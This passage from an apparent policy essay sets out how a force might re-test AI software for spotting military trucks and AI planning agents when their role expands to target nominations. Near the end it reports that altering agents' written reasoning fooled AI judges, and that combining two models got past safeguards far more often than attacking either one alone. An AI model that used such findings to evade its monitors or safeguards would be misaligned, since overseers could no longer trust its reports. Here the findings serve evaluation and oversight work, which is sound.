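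A plan like the medical one could let developers retrain the truck software on more desert footage, as long as each new version passes the old tests. It shouldn't approve a move to nominations in advance, because the old tests don't measure whether a truck is worth attacking. Screening rules might require a new detection test when the camera changes but keep the evidence about how well analysts understand the display. A behavioural trigger might be a sudden doubling of flags at dusk.

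All three methods mainly address changes in a system or its behaviour, so a force still has to add changes of use to its list.

Nobody yet knows how large a change in behaviour has to be before a force should re-test a system, go back to an earlier version or withdraw it. Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue. The limit of 60 flags in the table is a guess, and a real programme would have to start with similar guesses and adjust them. But a baseline that engineers keep updating can hide a slow decline. To guard against this, they could keep a frozen copy of the approved version and run a sample of current data through it for comparison. This would show whether retraining had changed the results, but not whether people had found a new use for them.

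### Checking how people really use it

Suppose the software produces 18,000 flags in a month, and its log shows that officers copied 140 of them into nomination files. No copying was approved, so the headquarters is already using the software in an unapproved way, regardless of what it is now proposing.

The log won't show coordinates that someone wrote on paper. To find such cases, a reviewer could take 50 recent nominations and ask how staff first noticed each object. If 15 of them started with the truck software, people are relying on it more than the log shows.

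Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, recommends much of this, including that teams confirm the task specification is still valid and watch for misuse, changes in the operational context and loss of human skills. These are the right things to monitor, but someone has to be assigned to monitor them.

People also need an easy way to report problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. It adds that mature high-risk fields routinely collect near-miss reports, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. If an officer notices a bread van on the nomination list and removes it, no harm follows, but reporting the error still provides valuable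 evidence about the software.

Officers' approvals and rejections of a tool's output are also evidence for re-testing it. Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection with its reason, because when officers approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. A high approval rate could also mean that the software is very good. Planting known errors in an exercise helps to show which explanation is right.

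### Testing the new role with people

The old claim was that the software found nine trucks out of ten. The new one might be that artillery officers at this headquarters, each reviewing up to 100 nominations a day, approve at least 90 per cent of the real launchers and fewer than 5 per cent of the false nominations. Testers can measure those rates, but the officials who decide whether to field the software must set the limits. They should set them before the test, while nobody knows which limits the software can meet.

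Testers then prepare 1,000 nominations in a separate copy of the system, so that no planted target can reach a live list. Of these, 900 identify real launchers. Another 50 rely on outdated records, such as an entry for a launcher site that is now a bakery. The last 50 are planted fakes, including plywood decoys and altered database entries.

Ten officers each review 100 nominations during an eight-hour shift, or just under five minutes per nomination. Ten other officers judge the same objects in the same time, with the same footage and records but without the software's labels or ranking.

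To support the claim about false nominations, the officers with the software can approve no more than one of the 100. If their true error rate were 5 per cent, they would do that well less than one time in 20, assuming their mistakes were independent. If they approved four, the testers would need more cases, even though four might look like a pass.

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
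| Real launchers approved, out of 900 | 870 | 810 |
| Stale nominations approved, out of 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Planted fakes approved, out of 50 | 2 | 0 |

The headquarters should not field the software for nominations on this result, because officers using it approved 22 false nominations when the limit was one. A briefing would probably lead with the share of approvals that were correct, which was 870 of 892, or 97.5 per cent, but that figure depends on the testers' choice of cases. If half of all nominations were false in the same ways, only about 81 per cent of the approvals would be correct.

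The software did help officers recognise 60 more launchers, so it may be worth fixing. The officers were good at spotting fakes but bad at spotting stale records, perhaps because the screen didn't show when the drone had taken each image. Developers could display the date and block any nomination without a recent image. Testers would then need new cases, since the officers and developers have already seen the current ones.

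The exercise takes only 20 officer shifts, though preparing the cases takes much longer. Testers can keep some cases secret and reuse them for later releases, so they have fewer new ones to prepare each time. The headquarters also needs people who can understand the results. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that without technically capable buyers, Britain can't meaningfully apply its assurance requirements when it buys AI.

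A harder problem is that one nomination in ten was false, which may have kept the officers alert. Research reviewed by Richard and colleagues suggests that people pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable. If only one nomination in 200 were false, officers might miss a larger share of the errors. But at that rate, an exercise would need 20,000 nominations and 200 shifts to include 100 false ones, and there is no easy way around this yet.

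The results also apply only to people with similar training. CSET recommends qualifying operators, with examinations for those involved in lethal decisions, and regularly certifying that a unit can use the tool as its commander intends. Another headquarters that installs the same software should run at least a smaller version of the exercise with its own officers.

### Running it silently

If the corrected version passes the exercise, it can run beside the existing process for a month on live data, with its nominations hidden from everyone who makes targeting decisions. This silent run measures what the software would nominate in the war, whereas the exercise measured how officers handled cases that testers had chosen.

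During the month, staff nominate 200 objects in the usual way and the software nominates 600, with 150 objects on both lists. Investigators examine 150 objects chosen at random from the 450 that only the software nominated. They should also examine some of the objects on both lists, because the staff and the software may make the same mistake.

The truth is often hard to establish in a war, but a silent run has one advantage over strike records because the truck has not been destroyed. Analysts can follow it for several days or wait for a report from another source. They should do this without knowing whether the software nominated it.

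Suppose they can settle 90 of the 150 cases, and find that 63 nominations were right and 27 wrong. That makes 70 per cent of the settled nominations correct, but the share for all 150 could be anywhere from 42 per cent, if the other 60 were all wrong, to 82 per cent, if they were all right. A sound report would give this whole range, even before allowing for chance in the sample.

That range is too wide to support approving the software everywhere. If most of the unsettled cases are in the two towns, the headquarters could approve it for the desert roads and keep testing it in the towns. In places that only one sensor can reach, investigators may never settle enough cases, so the best option for now is to leave those places out of the approval.

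A commander might reasonably object that the silent software could spot a launcher about to fire on his troops. The testers should agree in advance on how to pass an urgent tip to an analyst, who would have to confirm it from another source. They should count these cases separately.

### An end date, an owner and emergencies

Even a successful test leaves some uncertainty. Richard and colleagues would manage it by setting conditions under which the evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining risk. The approval for the desert roads might last 90 days, or until one of the listed changes occurs. If nobody renews the approval, the software returns to its earlier role of counting trucks.

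The owner should be a named officer who can turn off the nomination function and whose success does not depend on how many targets the headquarters produces.

CSET similarly argues that commanders should be able to reverse a deployment, and should adjust or end it when changing conditions would affect the AI's performance. Lugo and Davis warn that a programme may be unable to return confidently to a version that worked if it doesn't record which data, model and settings went into each release.

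The most likely objection to re-testing is that it takes too long. *AI on the Frontline*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes battlefield AI going into use within months or even weeks of becoming technically feasible, ahead of doctrine and training. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, argue that effective assurance allows organisations to adopt AI rapidly. That is plausible if a force prepares its test cases and trains its testers before it needs them, but less so if each programme has to start from nothing. techUK's summary of the paper lists shortages of skills and long-term funding among the obstacles.

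The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that its organisations can't meet every requirement of JSP 936 immediately. The cover note tells those that fall short to understand the risk and "plan a route to compliance". This is realistic, but a plan without an end date could let an untested use continue for years.

In an emergency, a commander may want to use the software before testing ends. CSET cites the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System as a model for matching permission to risk. The system can fire autonomously, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and after following a well-known protocol. An emergency exception for the truck software could work similarly. A senior officer would have to sign it, it would lapse after 72 hours, and the requirement for a recent image would still apply. The headquarters would record every nomination made under the exception for later review.

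Such a rule makes it harder to bypass testing quietly, but it can't stop a commander whose superiors also want to bypass testing. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, and better testing can't prevent that. Outside inspectors or Congress could impose consequences afterwards, if they found out.

Publishing exact error rates could help an enemy design better decoys, so some results have to stay classified. Independent testers with security clearances could still examine them. A force could also publish the date of its last test and the number of emergency exceptions, which would reveal much less about the software's weaknesses. CSET urges the military to make at least some incident reports public, partly so other forces can avoid the same mistakes.

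### Narrower claims for AI agents

The procedure is harder to apply to an AI agent, which chooses its own steps and may remember earlier work. Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented testing methods don't support a broad claim such as "this planning agent is safe to use". They think testers could recover some confidence by making narrower claims, and they assess ten such claims.

| Narrower claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
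|---|---|---|
| The agent is suitable for one defined role and setting | Scenarios sampled from that setting | An enemy keeps changing the setting |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good-looking answer | Step-by-step review of recorded runs | Slow for people and unreliable for AI judges |
| Software checks dangerous actions against rules first | A program that blocks forbidden actions | Many military aims are too vague to write as rules |
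| Testers can tell a real change from normal variation | Many runs from the same starting point | Averages can hide serious instability |
| Testers can find the cause of a change | Replayed runs and altered memories | Systems rarely record where memories came from |
| Corrections reach everything that relied on an error | Tracing which decisions used which records | Harm may occur before every copy is corrected |
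| Component tests remain a guide to the whole team | Tests of the team in different arrangements | Normal variation can hide the effects |
| Testers can examine messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Standard formats are still emerging |
| Testers can trace how an error spread | Faults planted where agents hand over work | Checks can miss errors in the right format |
| Testers can detect new group behaviour | Monitoring for changes over time | Nobody has validated the warning levels |

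The claim about a defined role draws on automated driving, where engineers specify the weather, road types and speeds a car is designed for and then test it within those limits. Military command is harder to specify because an enemy tries to create conditions the testers left out.

A program that blocks forbidden actions is probably the most useful of these methods for targeting. For example, it can block an agent's attempt to nominate a target without an image from the past day, however the agent reached that point. But the program can confirm only that a recent image exists, not that anyone has examined it properly.

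Measuring normal variation is also fairly practical. Testers could give an agent the same problem 50 times, with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. If it nominates a certain warehouse in 31 runs before an update and 34 afterwards, the difference may be chance. If the number falls to five, something has probably changed.

Methods for recognising a bad plan are much less settled. Reading every step of a long run takes a long time, so some researchers use a language model as the judge. In the first benchmark to compare such judges with expert labels, none did well on every type of task. In another experiment, researchers changed the agents' written reasoning but not their actions, and the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues would use AI judges to explore results and decide what needs attention, but not to certify a system.

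Claims about teams of agents are even weaker. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent when attacking either model alone. The experiment didn't involve a military system, but it is a good reason to retest the whole team whenever someone adds an agent.

Many of these methods come from recent preprints, and researchers have not validated them for military command. The largest gap is in testing the person who supervises the agent. In the truck exercise, testers could score each officer because they knew which nominations were false. They have no such fixed set of answers when an agent keeps changing a commander's priorities. Testers can count how often an officer steps in, but they have no agreed criteria yet for how well she must understand the agent, how much time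 she needs, or how many agents she can supervise at once.
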